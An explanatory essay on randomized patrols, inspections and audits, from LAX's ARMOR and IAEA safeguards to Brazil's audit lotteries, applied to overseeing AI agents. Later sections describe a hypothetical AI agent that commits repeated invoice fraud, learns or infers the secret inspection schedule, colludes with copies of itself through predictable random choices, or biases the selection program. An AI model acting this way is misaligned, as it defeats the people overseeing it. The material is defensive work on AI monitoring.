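The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on commercial flights, began using a related program called IRIS in October 2009, at first in a limited trial on international flights. The service had far more targets to protect than the airport police, and its officers couldn't move freely between them, because a marshal in New York can't board a flight leaving Los Angeles and each trip has to bring the marshal home.

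These constraints can make part of a random schedule predictable. Jain and colleagues give the example of one marshal who can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. The marshal can choose by tossing a coin but will be on flight 2 either way.

The program also needed four values for every flight. For one week's 2,571 flights between the United States and a single region, officials would have had to enter 10,284 numbers. The developers instead asked them to rate features of flights, which took 114 entries regardless of the number of flights. Obvious candidates are the number of passengers and the places a plane flies over, but the service keeps its actual method secret.

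### Simulations, arrests and expert opinion

The developers first compared ARMOR with schedules that gave every terminal the same chance of a dog patrol. Jain and colleagues used values that LAX supplied to calculate an average score for the police over four versions of the game, where a higher score was better.

| Schedule | Dog teams | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 6 | −1.47 |
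| ARMOR | 3 | 1.11 |
| ARMOR | 5 | 3.38 |
| ARMOR | 6 | 4.41 |

Three well-placed teams did better than six placed without regard to the differences between terminals. In a similar test with real flights but invented values, random assignment with equal chances scored 19% lower than IRIS's method for the largest region.

ARMOR was almost certain to do better in these comparisons, because the simulated attacker had the values and behaviour that the program assumes. The comparisons measure how much the police gain by weighting the terminals if the model is right, but they can't test whether the model is right.

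Another simulation compared ARMOR with two schedules modelled on what the police had done before. One moved a single checkpoint around the five roads in a fixed order, and the other chose roads at random but never the same road two days running. The simulated attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. ARMOR scored higher than both, partly because the attacker could predict the other two schedules and partly because those schedules didn't account for the differences between targets.

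Jain and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people played the attacker against ARMOR's schedules. The schedules generally did very well, although a method that exploited people's predictable mistakes might have done even better.

The field results are harder to interpret. Officers detected 4 drug offences at LAX checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. However, the number of checkpoints changed over this period, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions. Offence counts are also an ambiguous measure of deterrence, because officers would have found fewer drugs if criminals had learned to stay away from the airport.

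In January 2009 officers found weapons at checkpoints seven times, including 16 handguns and several rifles in one case. Three of the seven finds led to no arrest, so at least some of these drivers were probably not planning an attack.

Experts mostly praised the system. The airport's police director said it "makes travelers safer", and an outside review by transport security specialists called it a key part of the airport's defences. The air marshals evaluated IRIS internally and adopted it, but did not publish the details. Jain and colleagues suggest that continued use by both agencies may be the most conclusive evidence that the systems work. That seems too generous, because an agency might keep a program that saves its staff hours of scheduling even if it does nothing to stop terrorists.

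Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, credit programs of this kind with saving the US government more than $100 million. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the schedules prevented.

### Why rare attacks leave so little evidence

Nobody can show from the record at LAX that ARMOR deterred a terrorist attack. Suppose an airport has a 5% chance of an attack each year and a new schedule makes no difference. It would still have an 86% chance of going three years without an attack. It would take 59 years without an attack for chance to become an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard, and by then almost everything else about the airport would have changed.

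Jain and colleagues considered switching between the old and new schedules for six months to a year, but decided against it. For a fair comparison, the economy, world politics and the number of would-be attackers would all have had to stay the same. Attackers also respond to the security they observe over time, so repeated switching would not have shown how they respond to either schedule. The researchers also mention ethical concerns.

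Random schedules are easier to evaluate when violations are common. The economists in Chile could send shoppers to buy illegal fish. The Los Angeles Metro has about 300,000 riders a day and loses an estimated $5.6 million a year to people who don't buy tickets. Tambe and colleagues describe TRUSTS, a program that randomly selects routes for the ticket inspectors. The sheriff's department was testing it by measuring how much revenue it recovered. Success would support the general method, but terrorists may respond to patrols very differently from fare dodgers.

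Another option is to have a team analyse the patrols from an attacker's point of view, as the US Coast Guard did with its random harbour patrols. Such a team can find gaps in a schedule, but it can't measure how many real attackers the schedule deterred.

### Attackers who don't watch

ARMOR assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities. A real attacker might watch for a few days or not at all, and watching briefly can mislead him. Pita and colleagues report that, during a particular shift at LAX, one of the five checkpoints accounted for just under 5% of the placements in one week and nearly 24% in another.

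Yin and co-authors (2010) proved in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that in many security games, the police can use the same plan whether or not the attacker knows it. Under a condition on which targets a patrol can cover together, the best plan against an attacker who has observed the probabilities is also a sound plan against one who has not. In the two-terminal example, the attacker gets 2 at either terminal under the two-thirds plan, so his beliefs about the patrol don't matter. But Yin and co-authors also found that many of these results fail when the attacker can strike several targets, which may be a more realistic assumption for an AI system.

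### Wrong values and human overrides

Experts have to guess how much terrorists value each terminal. Suppose terminal B in the two-terminal example is worth 5 to the attacker, not the estimated 3. The two-thirds plan leaves B unpatrolled two-thirds of the time, so he can gain 3.33 on average by attacking it. An even split would have limited him to 3. A weighted plan can therefore be worse than an even one if the weights are wrong.

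Officers can also change the schedule. Suppose ARMOR has two checkpoints to place on roads A, B and C, and chooses A and B 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, the police will be on A and B for certain. ARMOR warns officers about some changes of this kind but still allows them. The police asked for this freedom because they sometimes have information that isn't in the program, for example that an important visitor is arriving, which an attacker may also know.

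In practice, officers at LAX did not change the schedules. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers thought the schedules were good, but it is also hard to tell a good random schedule from a bad one by looking at it. Officers could also ask for a new random schedule, but rarely did. Rejecting every schedule that kept a checkpoint on the same road for two days would have brought back the old pattern.

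### Too few patrols

Random patrols help less when there are many equally valuable targets. If one patrol has to guard ten terminals that are each worth 6, a fixed patrol loses 6 because the attacker goes to an unguarded terminal. The best random plan covers each terminal 10% of the time and still loses 5.4 on average. In the LAX simulation, three teams scheduled by ARMOR could outperform six only because the terminals differed in value and the six teams ignored the differences.

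A study of robot guards also found that the number of guards matters more than how they choose their routes. Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, simulated buildings patrolled by 1 to 12 robots. To succeed, an attacker had to spend between 30 seconds and 3 minutes at one point without a robot arriving. A machine-learning attacker succeeded 91% of the time against one robot and 44% of the time against twelve. Across patrol methods, success rates ranged only from 64% to 74%.

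The most random of the four methods performed worst. Each robot chose its next stop at random from the neighbouring points. The attacker couldn't predict these choices, but it could see where the robots were and wait until they had left a large area empty. The other methods tried to visit every point often. Random patrols need to cover the whole area reasonably well, even if that makes them somewhat easier to predict.

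### When the attacker is an AI system

ARMOR's attacker finds the best target every time, but human attackers often don't. For this reason the Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, uses a *quantal response* model, in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. In its standard form, the probability of attacking target $t$ is

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U(s)}}$$

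where $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. If the patrol splits its time evenly between the two terminals, so that A is worth 3 and B 1.5, an attacker with $\lambda=1$ chooses A about 82% of the time. With $\lambda=4$, he chooses it more than 99% of the time.

A capable AI system may be closer than people are to the perfect attacker that ARMOR assumes, so reusing a patrol plan that relies on people's mistakes is risky. The two-thirds plan concedes 2 to any single attack, however clever the attacker is.

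In other games, though, a precise attacker can be easier to plan for than a careless one. Suppose terminal B is still worth 3 to the attacker, but the police would lose 12 from an attack there. Under the two-thirds plan he is indifferent between the terminals, and the police lose 2 on average if he picks A and 8 if he picks B. If they reduce coverage of A to 65%, his expected gain is 2.1 at A and 1.95 at B. A precise attacker will then choose A, but a careless one may not notice the difference and may choose B.

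Such fragile plans are common. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved that for almost all possible values, the defender's best plan either uses no randomness or leaves the attacker a second choice that is just as good for the attacker but worse for the defender. Games where one side loses exactly what the other gains, like the original two-terminal example, are an exception. So overseers should leave a margin for error, particularly if they don't know what an AI system is trying to achieve.

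ARMOR's attacker also strikes only once, which is reasonable for a terrorist who expects to die or go to prison. An AI agent that pays false invoices might keep going until someone catches it. If it keeps what it has gained, its expected total from target $t$, worth $v_t$ each time, is

$$v_t\,\frac{1-c_t}{c_t}$$

Under the two-thirds plan, the attacker's expected total gain is 3 at terminal A and 6 at terminal B. Each attack on B gains him less, but he can expect two successes there before the patrol catches him. The best plan against him reduces coverage of A to about 59%, and he still gains about 4.2 in total. A plan that is best against a single attack can therefore guard too lightly against small, repeated thefts.

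If the agent faces no penalty for being caught, changing the probabilities won't help for long, because it can keep trying, as in Peterson's model of repeated drafts. Overseers would have to limit its attempts or penalise failure, for example by suspending its access after the first violation.

An AI system may learn about patrols faster than a person watching from a car. The attacker in the robot study started each run with no training and learned only from what it saw. It succeeded 60% of the time when it had five minutes to watch and attack, and 76% when it had an hour. Attacks at a random time and place succeeded 52% to 53% of the time. The attacker was a small neural network, not a general-purpose AI model, and the researchers let it see every robot's position at all times. An outsider would rarely have that much information, but an AI agent that handles an organisation's schedules might.

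Kim and colleagues, who include a member of the ARMOR team, propose using these games to decide where people should check AI systems and the data used to train them. The attackers they consider are mostly people, such as paid annotators who deliberately give a model bad feedback. They suggest planning for an attacker who knows the probabilities, since a plan that survives a partial leak will probably survive a smaller one. They also expect the values to be hard to estimate, because developers would need to know how much harm each piece of bad feedback does to the finished model.

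Leaking the draw would be much worse than leaking the probabilities. Ward and colleagues also simulated an attacker that knew in advance where every robot would go. Given an hour, it succeeded 97% of the time, and against the random patrol it almost never failed. ARMOR and IRIS ran on computers with no network connection. An organisation that uses AI agents to manage its calendars and assign its staff would have to keep the draw where those agents can't read it, and tell reviewers where to go without using a system the agents can see.

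## Public rules with secret draws in nuclear inspections and government audits

Nuclear inspectors and government auditors need to choose whom to check in a way that nobody can predict but outsiders can verify. A state wants to know that inspectors aren't singling it out, and a mayor wants to know that the president's allies are just as likely to be audited. The Los Angeles airport police also have to keep each day's schedule secret from attackers, but they don't have to prove to those attackers that the draw was fair.

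### What nuclear inspectors agree in advance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a written agreement with the agency, each state describes its plants, reports how much nuclear material each one holds, and agrees which points inspectors may visit. A standard agreement also limits the amount of routine inspection, for example to 50 person-days a year at a reactor. Plant operators therefore know the rules, where inspectors may go, and the most routine inspection they can face in a year.

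He usually knows the date as well, because the agency normally gives notice.

| Type of visit | Notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection, plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | At least 24 hours |
| Routine inspection, other material | At least one week |
| Access to another place on a site during an inspection there | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None |

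The agency's model agreement of 1972 allows it to make some routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. But where practicable, the agency must tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect.

Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* says random inspections became attractive in the 1980s because the number of nuclear plants was growing while the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget was not. Visits are still scarce. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 locations that year, which is little more than two per location.

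The first formal scheme, from 1983, covered plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Such a plant could secretly produce weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors may visit the centrifuge halls at random, 4 to 12 times a year. The centrifuge design is sensitive, so the agreement also specifies what inspectors may do there.

At plants that make reactor fuel, the agency wants to verify everything that enters and leaves without stationing someone at the gate. It uses short-notice random inspections, which work roughly as follows:

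1. The operator records the contents of each new item, such as a cylinder of uranium, in a secure electronic mailbox. He can't change the entry later.
2. The item stays at the plant for an agreed time.
3. The agency chooses inspection dates at random, so that every item has some chance of a check before it leaves.
4. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare items with their entries.

The operator has to declare the contents before knowing whether anyone will check them. Suppose inspectors come on a quarter of the possible dates and measure everything on hand. A single false entry then has a 25% chance of being found. If the operator needs ten false entries, each covered by a different possible inspection, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 94%.

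These inspections also make it harder for an operator with two plants to lend material from one to the other so that inspectors count it twice. The agency can prevent this by inspecting both plants at the same time, but that is hard to organise. At fuel plants it may use short-notice random inspections instead, since an operator who doesn't know when inspectors will come can't have the borrowed material ready.

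Trials showed that the method was workable but imperfect. In a six-month trial at a Westinghouse plant in 1993, inspectors made eight unannounced visits, mostly straight after travelling from Canada, according to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*. Sanborn and Lu report that a small share of items left or entered production before anyone could check them. An operator who knows which items move quickly could falsify the entries for those. In a Swedish trial in 1995 and 1996, inspectors could reach the production area within 30 minutes but lacked the resources for an adequate chance of finding defects. Nobody was trying to divert material in these trials, so they tested the logistics but not the deterrent effect.

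Random selection also made the agency's work harder to report. Experts who met in 1991 worried about keeping inspection plans confidential, inspectors' morale, and what the agency should say about plants that were not selected. A 1988 study found that checking a few randomly chosen categories of material could detect more than checking a little of everything, because the checks for each category take time to set up. But such a plan could violate the agency's criteria for a complete inspection even if it improved detection. An overseer that is itself audited on how many checks it completes may therefore have a reason to avoid random checks.

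### One inspection in two periods

The agreement caps the number of routine inspections, at one a year for the smallest facilities. After that inspection, the operator knows that no other routine inspection is due until the next year, although the agency can still call a special inspection if it has grounds for one.

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed this problem in 1962 for arms control treaties. The simplest version has two periods and one inspection. The inspector gains 1 if she catches a violation, loses 1 if she misses one, and gets 0 if there is no violation. The operator's payoffs are the reverse. He can violate once, and he sees whether she has used her inspection.

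Let $p$ be the chance that the inspector comes in the first period. If the inspectee violates at once, he gains 1 with probability $1-p$ and is caught and loses 1 with probability $p$, so his expected gain is $1-2p$. If he waits, he can see whether she has already come. If she has, he can violate safely and gain 1. If she hasn't, she is certain to come later, so he behaves and gains 0. Waiting is therefore worth $p$.

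| Chance of an inspection in the first period | Gain from violating at once | Gain from waiting | What the inspector concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 33% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

She concedes least when the operator gains equally from both options:

$$1-2p=p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac13$$

The inspector does better by usually saving her visit for the second period than by choosing evenly between the two. An even split makes the date hardest to guess, but half the time it uses up the inspection in the first period and leaves the second unprotected.

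If the operator couldn't see whether the inspection had taken place, the inspector could choose between the two periods with equal probability and have an expected loss of zero, because a violation in either period would fail as often as it succeeded. In this example, the whole loss of 1/3 therefore comes from the operator's ability to observe the inspection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes visits that an operator can observe from remote surveillance that he may not notice. Another advantage of reading an AI agent's logs without its knowledge is that the agent can't tell whether a check has already happened.

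With more periods, a single inspection protects very little. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general formula. If there are $n$ periods, $m$ inspections and one intended violation, the inspector concedes

$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}}$$

where $b$ is the operator's loss if she catches him, compared with a gain of 1 if she doesn't. With $b=1$ and twelve monthly periods, one inspection concedes 0.85, four concede 0.42 and six concede 0.18. A heavier penalty helps too. In the two-period game, raising $b$ from 1 to 9 cuts the concession from 1/3 to 1/11.

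An inspector usually doesn't know which violations she missed between visits. Von Stengel proves that in his model she doesn't need to know, because her best schedule is the same whether the operator plans one violation or many, and whether or not some have already succeeded. This holds only if each penalty is proportional to what the operator would have gained from that violation. The model also assumes that an inspection always detects a violation under way, which the visits to Chilean fish stalls did not.

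In this game, the first detection also stops the operator from violating again, which matters a great deal if he wants to violate repeatedly. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, study a version in which a smuggler who gets caught pays a fine and carries on. Suppose there are 20 days, one inspection, and a fine equal to the gain from one successful violation. The smuggler's expected net gain is about 18 times that amount if he can carry on, but about 9 times if the first detection stops him for good. An organisation that corrects an AI agent's violation and lets it go back to work is playing the version in which the smuggler carries on.

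### Why the inspector gains by announcing the odds

In the two-period game, the inspector can tell the operator that the chance of an early visit is one-third, and the operator still gains no more than one-third, as with the published patrol plan at the two airport terminals. Announcing the odds makes the inspector no better or worse off.

It does help under a more realistic assumption that Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s. An arms inspector would rather find no violation than catch one, because any violation means the treaty has failed to prevent it. Suppose her payoff is −1/2 for a caught violation and still −1 for a missed one, while the operator's payoffs stay the same.

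If neither side can commit to a plan, the operator violates in the first period two-thirds of the time, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average. If she can commit to a one-third chance of an early visit, the operator gains the same from violating at once as from waiting. A very slightly higher chance makes waiting better for him, so he violates only after she has used her inspection. Her average loss falls to about 1/3, and he is hardly worse off.

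The inspector must be bound by the draw. If the operator is going to comply in the first period, she would rather save her visit for the second. An operator who expects this will violate at once, and the benefit of committing to the draw disappears. So von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose odds the operator can verify. Proof that the draw is honest helps the inspector and is also a courtesy to the people she inspects.

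The same reasoning could apply to an organisation that employs AI agents. The organisation would rather catch an agent in the middle of a fraud than miss it, but it would prefer to deter the agent from trying. As with other inspections, deterrence only works if the agent responds to the risk of detection.

### Brazil's public lotteries

Brazil's federal government pays its municipalities to run schools, clinics and sanitation, and once did little to check how mayors spent the money. In 2003 its comptroller's office began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery, as Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) describe in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* The office held the draws alongside the national lottery in the capital. It soon settled on drawing 60 municipalities every two to four months, and by February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits.

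After each draw, the office randomly selects projects, such as the building of a school, to examine in each chosen municipality. It then sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks. They can't add projects themselves. If they find clear evidence of corruption outside those projects, headquarters decides whether to extend the audit. This makes it harder for an auditor to persecute or favour a mayor. Since 2005 the audits of larger towns have covered only a few policy areas, which also vary at random between lotteries.

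Mayors learn of an audit before the auditors arrive, but the warning helps them less than it would help the operator of a nuclear plant, because the auditors examine the previous three or four years. A week may be long enough to forge a receipt, but it is too short to build a missing school.

On average, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of selection in each lottery. At the average pace of the first 40 lotteries, a mayor would face about 13 in a four-year term, with roughly a one-in-six chance of at least one audit. Mayors can also predict a gap after each audit, because the office doesn't audit the same municipality again until three more lotteries have passed. But a later audit can still cover money that went missing during the gap, so the gap is less useful to a mayor than an unmonitored day is to a polluter.

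Avis and colleagues compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. The lottery had chosen both groups, so they were otherwise similar. Auditors found about 8% less corruption in the municipalities with an earlier audit. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely. In municipalities with local media, having one more audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

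The researchers considered whether mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better, as the Chilean vendors learned to hide fish, and found no support for this. But the auditors supplied the data, so it would not include corruption hidden by methods that fooled them completely.

The 8% does not measure the effect of the whole programme, because municipalities without an earlier audit also knew about the lottery and may have become more honest as a result. The study also did not compare random audits with scheduled ones. It does mention a contrasting case in Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate audits. Reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption there for a time, but the effect faded in later rounds. Brazil and Puerto Rico differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence for random selection.

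A separate experiment comes closer to testing Maschler's idea. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, about a year later, but did not say which ones. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. According to results from Zamboni and Litschig, cited by Avis and colleagues, the share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

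### Certain audits in Indonesia

An overseer with enough staff can audit everyone, which makes a draw unnecessary. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and published the results in 2007 as *Monitoring Corruption*. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials told some of them before construction began that an audit was certain.

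Avis and colleagues say that about 24% of reported spending was missing in Olken's study, and that making audits certain reduced this by 8 percentage points. A predictable audit can therefore work well, but much of the money still disappeared even though everyone knew that auditors were coming. Even a certain audit is a weak threat if it is unlikely to find anything punishable, and Avis and colleagues note Olken's explanation that these audits mostly revealed poor management, not outright theft.

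Olken also found that relatives of the people running a project were more likely to get paid work on it when an audit was certain. This looks like displacement, because an auditor can check the gravel in a road against the receipts, but hiring a relative who does the work leaves accurate records. A lottery would not have solved this, because the auditors would still have looked in the same places. An organisation that reviews every payment an AI agent makes may likewise push misconduct into work that involves no payments.

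### How outsiders can check a draw

The people who run a draw may cheat. A comptroller could spare allies, and a reviewer could avoid cases that require a lot of work. Brazil lets people watch the draw, but a computer's random choice is harder to observe.

Election officials in Colorado combine public rules with a random draw. Each county submits a list of its paper ballots and the results from its counting machines. State officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit number. A published computer program uses this number as a *seed*, or starting value, to choose the ballots that officials will compare with the machine results. Anyone can run the program with the same seed and confirm that officials examined the right ballots.

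Officials must commit to their results before the dice are rolled. Otherwise, a dishonest official could falsify only the results that nobody was going to check. Nuclear operators have to fill in their mailbox before the inspection for the same reason, and chance decides afterwards which of their records to test.

A public seed would ruin a schedule of future inspections, because anyone could calculate all the dates. An inspector can instead use a *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint, or work back from the fingerprint to a long random text. An inspector who wants a 20% chance of a visit each day could proceed as follows:

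1. In December she chooses a long random secret and publishes its hash.
2. An independent person then rolls dice in public.
3. Each morning her computer hashes the secret, the dice number and the date together, and converts the result into a number from 0 to 99. She inspects if it is below 20.
4. After the year ends, she publishes the secret. Anyone can check it against the hash from December, recalculate every result and compare the dates with her visits.

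The secret has to be long, because if the inspector hashed only "17 March", an operator could hash all 365 dates and see which one matched. The dice stop her from trying thousands of secrets until one produces the schedule she wants. Once she has published the hash, she can't change the secret to suit the dice, and nobody else can work out the schedule from the dice without the secret.

This scheme has no fixed number of visits for the operator to count. In a year of 250 working days the inspector would make 50 visits on average, but the total could easily be 40 or 60, so she needs flexible staff. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could similarly fix the overall frequency of inspections, rather than their number, and use a public randomising device.

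To avoid waiting a year for proof, she could use a separate secret for each day, publish all the hashes in December, and reveal each secret the following evening. An auditor could then spot a skipped inspection within a day, and an operator would learn nothing about the next day's inspections.

### Why a draw protects less than a cipher key

Cryptographers have long separated public rules from secret values. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key, the value used to encrypt a particular message, has to stay secret. Armies can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole system, and experts can look for weaknesses in a published system.

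The inspection schemes follow the same principle, with the secret draw as the key, but they are weaker than a good cipher in two ways. First, an attacker has essentially no chance of guessing a modern cipher key, whereas someone who guesses that the inspector won't come today will be right 80% of the time. Second, a secret draw only makes violations riskier, and whether it deters them still depends on the gain and the penalty.

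The published part of an inspection procedure may also contain weaknesses that a secret draw cannot fix, such as the payments office's failure to check that suppliers exist. An organisation can use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide what is safe to publish only after it has made the procedure strong enough to withstand publication. Publishing the procedure can help strengthen it because outsiders may report weaknesses, but they may also exploit them before the organisation fixes them.

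### Random inspections of AI developers

Yonadav Shavit applied similar ideas to AI data centres in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He wanted to let governments verify that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep evidence of how it trained the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that their records matched the developer's account.

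Inspectors can check a very large data centre with a small random sample. If a forbidden training run used 1% of the chips, and inspectors chose 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the chips involved. That chance hardly changes with the total number of chips. However, it holds only if the developer cannot alter the records or keep some chips off the inspectors' list, so Shavit's plan also includes tracking chips from the factory.

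Because the chips store their records, inspectors can look for a forbidden run after it has happened, as Brazil's auditors do with past activity. Outside assessors who want to see how a company normally works have a harder task, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warned that surprise visits force a developer to arrange vetting and access at short notice. The nuclear agreements suggest a way to reduce this burden. A developer could vet the assessors once, agree on what they may see, and keep staff available on a list of possible dates, and only the choice among those dates would have to stay secret.

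How much notice is safe depends on how quickly the developer could hide something. Moving heavy uranium cylinders within two hours would be difficult, but a developer could replace one AI model with another in minutes. It could therefore submit a daily hash of each model it is running, as fuel plants submit their mailbox entries. Assessors who arrived later could confirm that the model they were shown was the one declared. The hash wouldn't reveal the model itself, which addresses the concern about trade secrets that also arises in centrifuge halls. But assessors couldn't use the hashes to discover a model that the developer had never declared.

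### When an AI system can read or make the draw

As with the airport schedules, a draw gives no protection if an AI system can read it early. Keeping it out of shared calendars may not be enough, because people and equipment have to get to the inspection site, and an agent that books travel could notice the preparations.

Letting an AI system make the draw is an even bigger problem. Language models asked for a random number tend to favour a few numbers, as people do, so another copy of the same model might guess the choice without communicating with it. A model that writes the selection program could also bias it, accidentally or deliberately. Dice and a published calculation avoid both problems, because people can recalculate the result with software the model didn't write.

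Recalculating the selections at the end of the year proves that the draw was fair, but it can't reveal whether the secret leaked. If the operator learns the inspector's secret in January, every selection will still match the hash.

The most secure solution is to hold the draw after the behaviour it will test, so that the selection cannot leak beforehand. The payments office could let an AI agent prepare payments all week, lock the complete list on Friday afternoon, and then roll dice to choose ten for review. The office would release the money after the review, as a fuel plant holds its cylinders for an agreed time. Suppliers would wait up to a week longer, and a fraudulent payment that the dice missed would still go out.

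An agent that defends a network against attacks can't wait for a draw, because it has to act within seconds, and it may do damage that no later review can undo. For such work, overseers have to protect a secret schedule of checks or check everything as it happens.

Overseers can also look for signs that the schedule has leaked. Suppose they check a random fifth of days, and a later search of the full logs finds 14 violations, all on unchecked days. If the agent had no idea which days they would check, this would happen only about 4% of the time. The agent might have seen the schedule in advance, or it might only have noticed the checks as they took place. To find out which, the overseers could put a false review date in a calendar the agent can read, then check whether its behaviour changes on that day.
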